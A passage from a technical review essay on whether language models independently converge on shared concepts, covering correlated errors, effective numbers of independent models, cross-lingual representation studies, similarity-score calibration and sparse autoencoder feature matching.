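where P(a|g) is the share of the time that a model continues fragment g with a, and each sum covers all fragments and continuations. Suppose there is one fragment with two possible continuations. If one model chooses them 75% and 25% of the time and the other 25% and 75%, then S is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. A standard algorithm turns the similarities into a family tree.

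Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. To check it, they used five models whose developers had disclosed their descent from Mistral 7B. The tree built from mathematical text had the right branches. The tree built from fragments of computer code did too, but its root was in the wrong place. The larger trees mostly grouped models into their known families. They also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, which come from different developers but were each trained on a version of Common Crawl.

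Yax and colleagues note that the biological analogy is imperfect, because tree-building methods assume that common ancestors are extinct, whereas Mistral 7B is still available and was among the models they compared. A more serious limitation for judging universality is that the tree is built from the models' similarities, so two models that came to behave alike independently would also appear as close relatives. Typologists can avoid this circularity by using trees that historical linguists have reconstructed from other evidence.

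### Shared mistakes

When two models give the same right answer, they may agree simply because it is right. A shared mistake is stronger evidence that the models are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

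Models from the same company agreed more on both leaderboards. So did models with the same base architecture, though Kim and colleagues could check this only on Hugging Face. We would expect both results from common descent. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Shared training text could explain this, but so could the questions themselves. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than if they chose at random. And if the answer key contains an error, two good models will agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

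Company names can be a poor guide to whether models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A researcher who took one model from each company would have counted them as two cases, just as Perkins may have counted one language family three times.

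Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline to account for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models from 20 providers, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. They also measured how differently the two models wrote by testing how much better a program compressed the two models' answers to open-ended prompts together than separately, after adjusting for length and the frequency of individual characters.

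Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Still, when groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. Tieman and Markou suspect that the 38 models differ so little because their training data and designs are similar, and possibly because of *distillation*, in which one model is trained on another's output.

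A higher figure comes from forecasting, but it is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Errors from different models had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this correlation.

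But subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors alike even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people who have never met each pick random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each person's numbers have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This is almost as high as the correlation between the models. The models forecast much better than random guessers, so they may well share weaknesses, but the correlation does not measure how much of their similarity comes from those weaknesses. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which come from earlier work and not from the same 568 questions.

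### Counting the independent cases

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a sample. Suppose n models each provide a measurement with variance σ², and any two measurements have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent measurements would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

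m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models with an assumed correlation of 0.6 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. As the number of models grows, the equivalent number of independent models approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a million of these models would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

Measured correlations have given similarly small counts of independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent models and also limits how much a panel of AI judges can add to a single one. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that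 classified software were worth about 1.6 independent models.

These figures are for answers, and the correlation for features could be higher or lower. It could also differ from one feature to another, just as two languages may have inherited their word order from a common ancestor but developed their colour words separately.

The formula also treats a correlation the same way whatever its cause. If a regularity in the world leads every learner to the same feature, models will agree about that feature even if they share no history. Putting their agreement into the formula would then make strong evidence of convergence look like redundancy. To count independent discoveries, a researcher needs to know how much agreement comes from shared history alone. That requires good records of how developers trained the models, or an experiment that removes some of the shared history.

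### Whether inheritance matters for oversight

Someone who cares mainly about oversight might reply that it doesn't matter whether models discovered their concepts or inherited them from people. Children learn most of their words from other people, and we don't distrust a child's concept of a dog for that reason. Inheritance may even be a better reason than independent discovery to expect a model's concepts to match ours. A learner that studied only the physical world might form concepts of trees and gears, but it would have little reason to form our concepts of politeness or legal contracts. A model trained on human writing could learn both.

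This reply is largely right, but the origin of a concept affects which cases we should expect models and humans to agree on. A concept that comes from a regularity in the world should extend to new cases with the same regularity, but if it comes from human writing, we have good reason to expect a match only on the sorts of cases people write about. In unfamiliar situations where human usage isn't settled, models might still agree with each other because their designs are similar.

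A model's inherited concepts may also depend on whose writing it learned from. A model that learned mostly from English could be a poor guide to the concepts of any community that has written little.

Models may inherit people's mistakes along with their concepts. Across five topics, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' overestimation of probabilities and that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. With so few topics, this could easily be chance (p = 0.053), but if models do share their overseers' biases, the overseers are unlikely to notice. Asking a second model would not help much if it had learned from the same text.

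Training on other models' output adds a further risk. If one model starts to use a word differently from people, later models may learn the new use from it. The models would then agree more with each other but less with people.

### Models that each learn from one language

Typologists look for unrelated languages, and AI researchers can similarly train each model on a different language. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, proposed doing this with models of the same design and size. They would train a sparse autoencoder on each model, match features across languages by how strongly their activations correlate, and look for features that recur in many models. Such features would be evidence that models can learn the same regularities without sharing training text.

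The abstract gives no results. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) published a fuller study, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, in August, but it compares whole representations rather than individual features. They used the Goldfish models, small models that were each trained on a single language. They gave models of nine languages translations of the same sentences and measured how closely each pair of models matched in which sentences they represented as similar. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score averaged 0.78 when the sentences corresponded and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one model's sentences. For individual words matched by translation, it was only 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling.

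The result does not depend on the Goldfish design. Five larger models from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports a shared internal structure in models trained separately on English, French and Chinese.

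Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use another's representations. They used translated sentences to find a rotation that aligned the English model's vectors with the German model's. They then rotated the English model's representation of one country and substituted it for that of another country in a German sentence about capital cities. In 85% of cases, this raised the probability the German model assigned to the inserted country's capital. Across five languages the figure ranged from 66% to 85%, compared with about 50% for random vectors. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the second model had to use the representation. But a higher probability does not mean the model would have answered with that capital.

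Results conflict on whether the rotation is necessary. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that representations moved between Goldfish models steer predictions in the expected direction without any learned mapping. But when Zhou and colleagues left out the rotation, their results were worse than chance. The studies used different tests, which may account for the difference.

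Training the models on separate texts removes one reason they might resemble each other, but others remain. All the models are transformers, and people who write in different languages often describe the same events or translate one another's work. Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1% English in the main training texts for the other languages, so stray English passages are unlikely to explain the result. Their check would not detect an article translated from English into French, which could carry over distinctions that English makes.

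The score also seems to depend on how closely related the languages are. It was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and it generally fell as the languages' grammars became less alike. The 36 language pairs are also not independent cases, because each language appears in eight of them.

Other experiments have found that the training language affects a model's representations. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It tests where 1,000 English concepts fall on contrasts such as red versus white. Even after the researchers aligned the models' representations, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than the English-only models did from each other.

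The use of translated test sentences is another limitation. Translators try to preserve meaning, so their sentences are poorly suited to revealing differences in how languages categorize things. A harder test would use passages about colours or spatial relations that speakers of the two languages are known to group differently. If models each trained on a single language shared a feature for green, even when one of the languages had only one word for both green and blue, that would be much stronger evidence of independent discovery.

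The best languages for this test would have had little contact with English or with each other, but such languages usually have little written text. The Goldfish family covers 350 languages, and some of its models were trained on only 5 megabytes of text. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on less text were less alike. If two such models failed to match, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned different concepts because their languages differ or had too little training text to learn the same ones.

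## Whether similarity scores show more than chance agreement

After Zhou and colleagues shuffled one model's sentences, the similarity score was still 0.17. Shuffling removes any real correspondence, so 0.17 is roughly what chance produces on that measure. A similarity score means little unless the reader knows its chance level, which depends on the measure, the size of the models and how many comparisons the researcher tried.

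### Two ways to compare whole representations

Neighbour overlap, the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over n inputs. It depends only on which inputs are nearest, not on how far away they are or how each model arranges the other inputs.

Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed another common measure, *centred kernel alignment* or CKA, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every input's vector and then builds a table K. The entry K(i, j) is the inner product of the vectors for inputs i and j, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. CKA measures how alike the two models' tables are:

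CKA = Σ K₁(i, j) K₂(i, j) / √(Σ K₁(i, j)² × Σ K₂(i, j)²)

Each sum covers all pairs of inputs, and CKA is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating the vectors or changing their overall scale doesn't change CKA, but unlike neighbour overlap, it depends on distances. The directions in which the inputs vary most affect the score most, so CKA can miss differences in fine detail.

The two measures can disagree almost completely. In this invented example, two models each place the same six inputs at points along a line:

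| Positions in one model | Positions in the other | Overlap (k = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 | 0, 1, 20, 21, 10, 11 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 103 | 0, 3, 1, 100, 103, 101 | 0 | 0.999 |

In the top row, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the models place two of the three pairs differently. In the bottom row, every input's nearest neighbour changes between the models, although both separate the same two groups of three.

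### Why larger models score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons why larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated.

One is width, the number of dimensions in a model's vectors. Take any dimension from each of two unrelated models. Over a limited number of inputs, their values will be slightly correlated by luck. CKA adds up the squares of these chance relationships, so positive and negative ones do not cancel out, and wider models have more of them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after shuffling as

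√(p₁p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions, which count for less when the inputs hardly vary along some of them. With 1,024 inputs, two models with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10 by chance. With 400 each, they would score about 0.39.

Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its chance level does not depend on how wide the models are. With n inputs, each has n − 1 possible neighbours. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.16 for vision and language models, about 16 times the chance level.

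The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers contained only random numbers, and the best CKA score rose as they added layers. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects often occur together.

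### Shuffling the inputs

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how high the scores go when no correspondence exists. They keep one model's vectors in order and shuffle the other's, so that a picture of a bridge might be paired with a caption about football. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, then compare all the layers again and record the best score, because searching through the layers is part of what raises the score. In their simulations they repeated this 200 times.

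They then sort the shuffled scores together with the observed one and take the score 95% of the way up the list as a threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s is the observed score and s_max is the highest possible one. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Suppose the observed score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.20 and the maximum is 1. The calibrated score is then 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. If the threshold were 0.01, which is closer to the chance level of neighbour overlap, the same 0.30 would become 0.29.

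Gröger and colleagues applied this to the pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used, with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, and they saw no systematic increase in the calibrated scores. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives most weight to inputs that are close together showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about how far apart they are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

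### Larger test sets

Some of an input's ten nearest neighbours in this test may have little to do with it, because they are the closest 1% of only 1,024 pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a car. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may agree on its nearest neighbour because nothing else is close. In a large collection, they can pick different neighbours, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

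Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on increasingly large collections. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap was stable. Overlaps were much higher between models trained on the same kind of data, with pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

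Agreement about broad topics could produce this pattern. Suppose two models sort 1,000 inputs into the same ten topics of 100 but agree about nothing within a topic. An input's ten nearest neighbours in each model come from the same 99 candidates, so the expected overlap is 10/99, or about 0.10, which is ten times the chance level. With a million inputs in the same ten topics, the expected overlap would fall to about 0.0001 for the ten nearest neighbours but remain about 0.10 for the nearest 1% of inputs.

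The real overlap did not fall quite so far. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the chance level for 15 million items, which is less than one in a million. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches they looked at in the large collections were near-duplicates that they had failed to remove.

The researchers also tested whether short captions caused the gap between vision and language models. They used an AI model to write longer captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes of object. Longer captions brought the vision and language models closer together, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. These results give less support to the idea that the models agree on coarse categories and disagree on detail. When the researchers ranked distances between photographs of the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% as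 high as agreement between vision models. When they compared the averages of whole classes, agreement between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The gap therefore seems to exist at both levels, and these figures do not show that it is much wider within classes.

Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, recent models did not continue the earlier trend, though it partly continued on two older measures of language prediction and common sense. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough, and that it remains after calibration. But it also finds that vision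 and language models are far less similar to each other than to models of their own kind.

### Global structure without distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them, so their result could be due to either difference. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate the two with a measure that covers the whole representation but ignores distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common:

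tree overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / (n − 1)

After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with model size. You et al. therefore argue that models converge in global structure as well as in local neighbourhoods.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how closely the two models agreed about its length:

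w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1 and almost 0 when t is 0.01. When t was 0.01, the scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. The formula guarantees some fall, since a stricter test gives any mismatch less weight. The increase with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. Agreement about distances does not seem to grow with model size the way agreement about neighbours does.

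The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, the shortest way to connect that input to the rest. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models and found that such links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. This helps explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join one cluster of neighbours to another, matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links matched more often in larger models.

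### Ordering the tests by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from using tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if any two models that pass it must also pass the other. Two models with the same distances between all inputs also rank the pairs of inputs in the same order, from closest to farthest. Models with the same ranking have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse does not hold, and models with the same neighbours can have different trees. Huh and colleagues describe idealised learners that match on all distances, but their main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker tests.

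*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences do not count. If a measure ignores too many differences, agreement becomes trivial. For example, a measure that ignored every reversible linear change could not distinguish typical representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

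Enlarging the test set also makes the test stricter, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it and the models have to agree about finer differences. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to this effect. They found a similar fall, from 0.091 to 0.0085, when they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, but the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed. The change of scale helps explain the collapse, but the result still matters because vision and language models fail a finer test that models of the same kind pass.

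Shi and colleagues' most important criticism concerns calibration. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best score tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models agree most. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, as in the earlier example, while a larger model has a best score of 0.34 and a threshold of 0.28. The larger model has a higher observed score but a lower calibrated score, 0.083 compared with 0.125.

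Something like this happened in real models. Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the size of a language model and its best CKA score with each vision model, then averaged the results:

| Family of language models | Size trend before calibration | Size trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

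The Pythia trend persisted because the observed scores rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers (the middle or the last), the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. The trend may therefore have disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' analysis because they calibrated the best score, rather than because global convergence was lacking.

But this does not show that models are converging globally. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The results also depended on how the researchers prepared the vectors. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend with model size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when they capped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without this step, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the trend in neighbour overlap,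 which had survived calibration, can reverse with a minor change in preparation. Shi and colleagues leave open whether models converge globally, which seems right on this evidence.

### A stricter null model

Shuffling the inputs is a much easier test to pass than the hue rotation that Kay and Regier used, which kept each language's colour terms well spaced. For colour terms, shuffling would mean reassigning a language's names among the 330 chips at random, so one word might cover a pale pink, a dark green and a brown. Two real languages would agree more than a real language and a shuffled one, even if they drew their boundaries in unrelated places, because both tend to give similar colours the same name.

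Shuffling keeps the distances between a model's vectors and changes only which input each vector belongs to. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses this kind of shuffle because scrambling the individual similarities would give "an implausibly easy null". But shuffling removes the tendency of similar inputs to have similar vectors, and even an untrained model can have that tendency. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between two image networks with random weights, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it with further training. Adjusting for similarity among the images lowered the random networks' score to 0.43.

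*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) used a more careful shuffle, which exchanged words only with others of the same length. Every comparison, including those with an untrained network, still scored higher than all the shuffled versions. Passing such a test shows that two representations are related, but not that either network has learned a concept.

The closest equivalent of rotating hues would be a null model that preserved each AI model's internal distances, the similarity that comes from the inputs themselves, and agreement about broad topics. One way to do this is to shuffle inputs only within a topic, so that pictures of dogs swap only with other pictures of dogs. In the earlier example with ten topics, this would raise the chance level from 0.01 to 0.10, and models that agreed only about topics would no longer appear to share anything more. Gröger and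 colleagues acknowledge that grouped inputs need such restricted shuffles. However, the result could depend on which topics the researcher chose.

Other researchers make the comparison stricter by changing the inputs. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) compares pictures with their true captions, with unrelated captions and with captions that are almost right, such as ones with two words swapped. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses groups of sentences that share a meaning, a grammatical form or some other property to test whether models still agree when the broad differences between inputs are gone.

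A null model can also be too strict if it preserves some of the structure it is meant to test for. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) examines how clearly language models separate categories of words. The separation seemed hundreds of times greater than chance when compared with random groupings. But random clouds of points that varied in the same directions and by the same amounts as the real vectors came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the real result. The categories help determine how the vectors vary, so this second comparison removes some real structure along with the chance effects.

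Similarity scores directly support only the first of the four claims about agreement, that models agree more than they would by chance. The evidence for this is very strong even for vision and language models, although much of the agreement may be about broad topics. The scores cannot establish independent discovery, because two models that had learned from the same text would pass these tests just as easily. They also cannot establish that the models' categories match human ones, or match them closely enough for oversight, because even a neighbour overlap of 1 does not determine where the boundaries between categories fall, as the example of six items on a line shows.

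## Whether matched features come from the models or from the method

Measures such as neighbour overlap compare whole representations, so they don't show which concepts two models share. To identify those, a researcher needs a list of each model's features, usually obtained by training a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has much the same role as an elicitation grid in typology. Just as a typologist chooses the number and colours of the chips, the researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder's dictionary can hold, how many can be active at once, and which text and model layer to learn them from.

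Speakers shown a colour grid group the colours themselves, whereas an autoencoder creates the groups by searching for directions that rebuild the model's representations within limits such as the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary may have one broad feature where a larger one has several narrow ones. Lucy's objection to colour research, that the procedure guarantees the universals, therefore has some force here too. Features may match across two models because the models are alike, or because the same procedure produces similar features from any model given the same text. A mismatch is also ambiguous, since the models may differ or the procedure may have divided the same representations in two ways.

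### Matching features after training

Lan and colleagues pair features from two separate dictionaries by their activation strengths, then compare the features' directions to test whether the paired features relate to one another in similar ways inside each model. This is more informative than comparing strengths again, since features paired by their strengths are bound to have correlated strengths.

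The comparison uses two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts with a table for each model, where each row gives the direction of that model's feature in one matched pair. It reduces each table to its main patterns of variation, finds weighted combinations of these patterns that correlate as strongly as possible across the two tables, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two features within each model, then measures how similar the rankings of these distances are across the two models.

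For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two sizes of a Google model, matched features scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA. Pairing the same features at random gave 0.009 and 0.0004. Son and colleagues studied the same two models in 2025 and found similar peaks of 0.73 and 0.22, again in the middle layers. SVCCA is more lenient because it allows one model's space to be stretched to fit the other's. The two models' spaces are very similar once stretching is allowed, but which features are close together is only weakly similar, though more than chance would produce.

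These scores describe only the pairs that pass the filters, and the filters can have a large effect. Lan and colleagues compared two dictionaries for a one-layer model trained on simple stories. Removing features that respond to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for randomly chosen tokens left it unchanged. They suggest that a model may use a punctuation mark to store information about the words before it. Two features could then respond to the same full stops but track different things. This is a good reason to remove such pairs from a test of shared concepts, but the final score then doesn't estimate how much the models have in common. In a comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, only 7% of pairs remained after filtering, and their SVCCA was 0.3.

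Scores for particular topics are harder to interpret. Son and colleagues combined features for nature with features for people and got an SVCCA of 0.63, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. For countries and people, the score was 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13. Son and colleagues suggest that models rarely group countries with people in training, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the two tests used different pairs of layers. Chance levels also vary with the size of the group. In Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, shuffled pairs scored 0.06 for 228 features about time but 0.17 for 21 features about countries. The real score for countries was 0.39, which was not statistically significant.

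### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's directions start as random numbers, which are determined by a number called the seed. If a dictionary lists the features a model really has, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same text in the same order, with different seeds.

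Each feature in these dictionaries has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. For each kind of vector, the researchers paired features one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

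By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to word fragments, often in languages other than English. Whether a researcher reported that the model had a feature for these citations might therefore have depended on which dictionary they had trained.

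This result weakens the evidence from failed matches more than the evidence from successful ones. If two dictionaries for the same model share only 30% of their features, a low rate of matches between two models doesn't show that the models differ. Dictionary quality also matters. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries for Pythia-70M with different seeds, using relatively little text, and the average SVCCA for the same layer was 0.376, lower than the 0.70 they found between two Gemma models with better-trained dictionaries.

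A shared seed can create the opposite problem by making features match more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to another group's finding that features match across neighbouring layers. The effect on comparisons between models of different sizes is less clear, because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

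The most useful comparison is between how well features match across models and how well they match across two dictionaries of one model. Ognev and colleagues matched each feature to the one it correlated with most strongly. The median correlation was 0.77 for two dictionaries of the same Qwen3 model, trained from different seeds, and 0.45 for separately trained dictionaries of different models. Matching the individual numbers in the models' vectors, without any dictionary, gave 0.14. So features correspond across models to some extent, but less closely than when only the seed differs. The 0.77 comes from only one pair of seeds, though, and could be higher or lower for other models.

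### Training one dictionary for several models

A researcher can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training a single dictionary for several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models, which had learned from unlabelled images, from images paired with text, and from labelled photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At each step, the training procedure picks one model i at random and uses its feature strengths to rebuild the representations of every model j:

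loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

Here Aⱼ contains model j's representations of a batch of images, Zᵢ the feature strengths from model i, and Dⱼ the feature directions for model j. Training favours features that the models share, because a feature that helps reconstruct all three models' representations reduces three terms of this sum, while a feature useful for only one model reduces one.

The method does not force complete agreement. When a feature was active in one model, it was active in both of the others on the same part of the image only 27% to 34% of the time on average. For roughly the 100 most important features, the figure was 50% to 80%. Some of the dictionary's features, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, were active almost only in DINOv2, the model trained on unlabelled images. Because the method is designed to find similarities, the differences that remain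 are fairly good evidence that the models really differ.

Thasarathan and colleagues also report that features the models share are more important. They found a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and the number of times it was active in all three models at once. But they calculate importance from a feature's average strength, which tends to be higher for features that are often active. These features also have more chances to be active in all three models at once, so some correlation would arise even if sharing had nothing to do with importance.

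They then compared the joint dictionary with dictionaries trained separately for each model. Only 23% to 38% of the joint dictionary's features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses, but it could also create features that none of the models uses. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because two dictionaries trained separately for the same model might overlap just as little. Training a second dictionary for each vision model would show how much overlap to expect.

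Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE, their joint dictionary for four language models, so that they could test each model separately once it was trained. Half of the time during training, the four models together determine which 128 of the 32,768 features are active, and the other half of the time a single model determines this for all four. After training, each model can determine its own active features.

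The correlation between models' feature strengths can depend heavily on whether features are selected jointly or separately for each model. With SPARC, an earlier joint method, the median correlation was 0.94 with joint selection and 0 with separate selection, partly because the separate test included many more features. With SharedSAE, the median fell only from 0.90 to 0.79.

SharedSAE's training rewards agreement, unlike the training of the two separate dictionaries of one model. So although its 0.79 is slightly above their 0.77, this doesn't mean that different models are as alike as two copies of the same model. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training promotes using the same features at similar strengths, which are two of their three criteria for a shared dictionary. In an earlier version, removing the part of the loss that rebuilds one model from another's features reduced the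 median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Even the 0.70 partly reflects the training, because the models still used a common selection of features.

They did not train directly for their third criterion, that a feature has the same meaning in every model. An AI model labelled the features, and a label counted as clear if it scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one of the four models. About 17% of the features passed, and their labels had an average clarity of 0.85 across the models. This is good evidence that some labels transfer, but most of the dictionary still has no reliable label. The models were also less alike in what the features do. Clarity scores correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for how well a label described a feature's effect on the output correlated at only 0.37.

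Ognev and colleagues also left each of the four models out of the dictionary's training in turn, then attached it to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder. The dictionary rebuilt the added model's representations 97% to 98% as well as a dictionary trained for that model alone. But the new encoder and decoder can do much of the adapting. Attaching an untrained model in the same way would show how much of this success depends on what the models have learned.

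### Labels for untrained models

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features are easy to describe. One AI model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a label, and then the same or another model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this method on untrained models.

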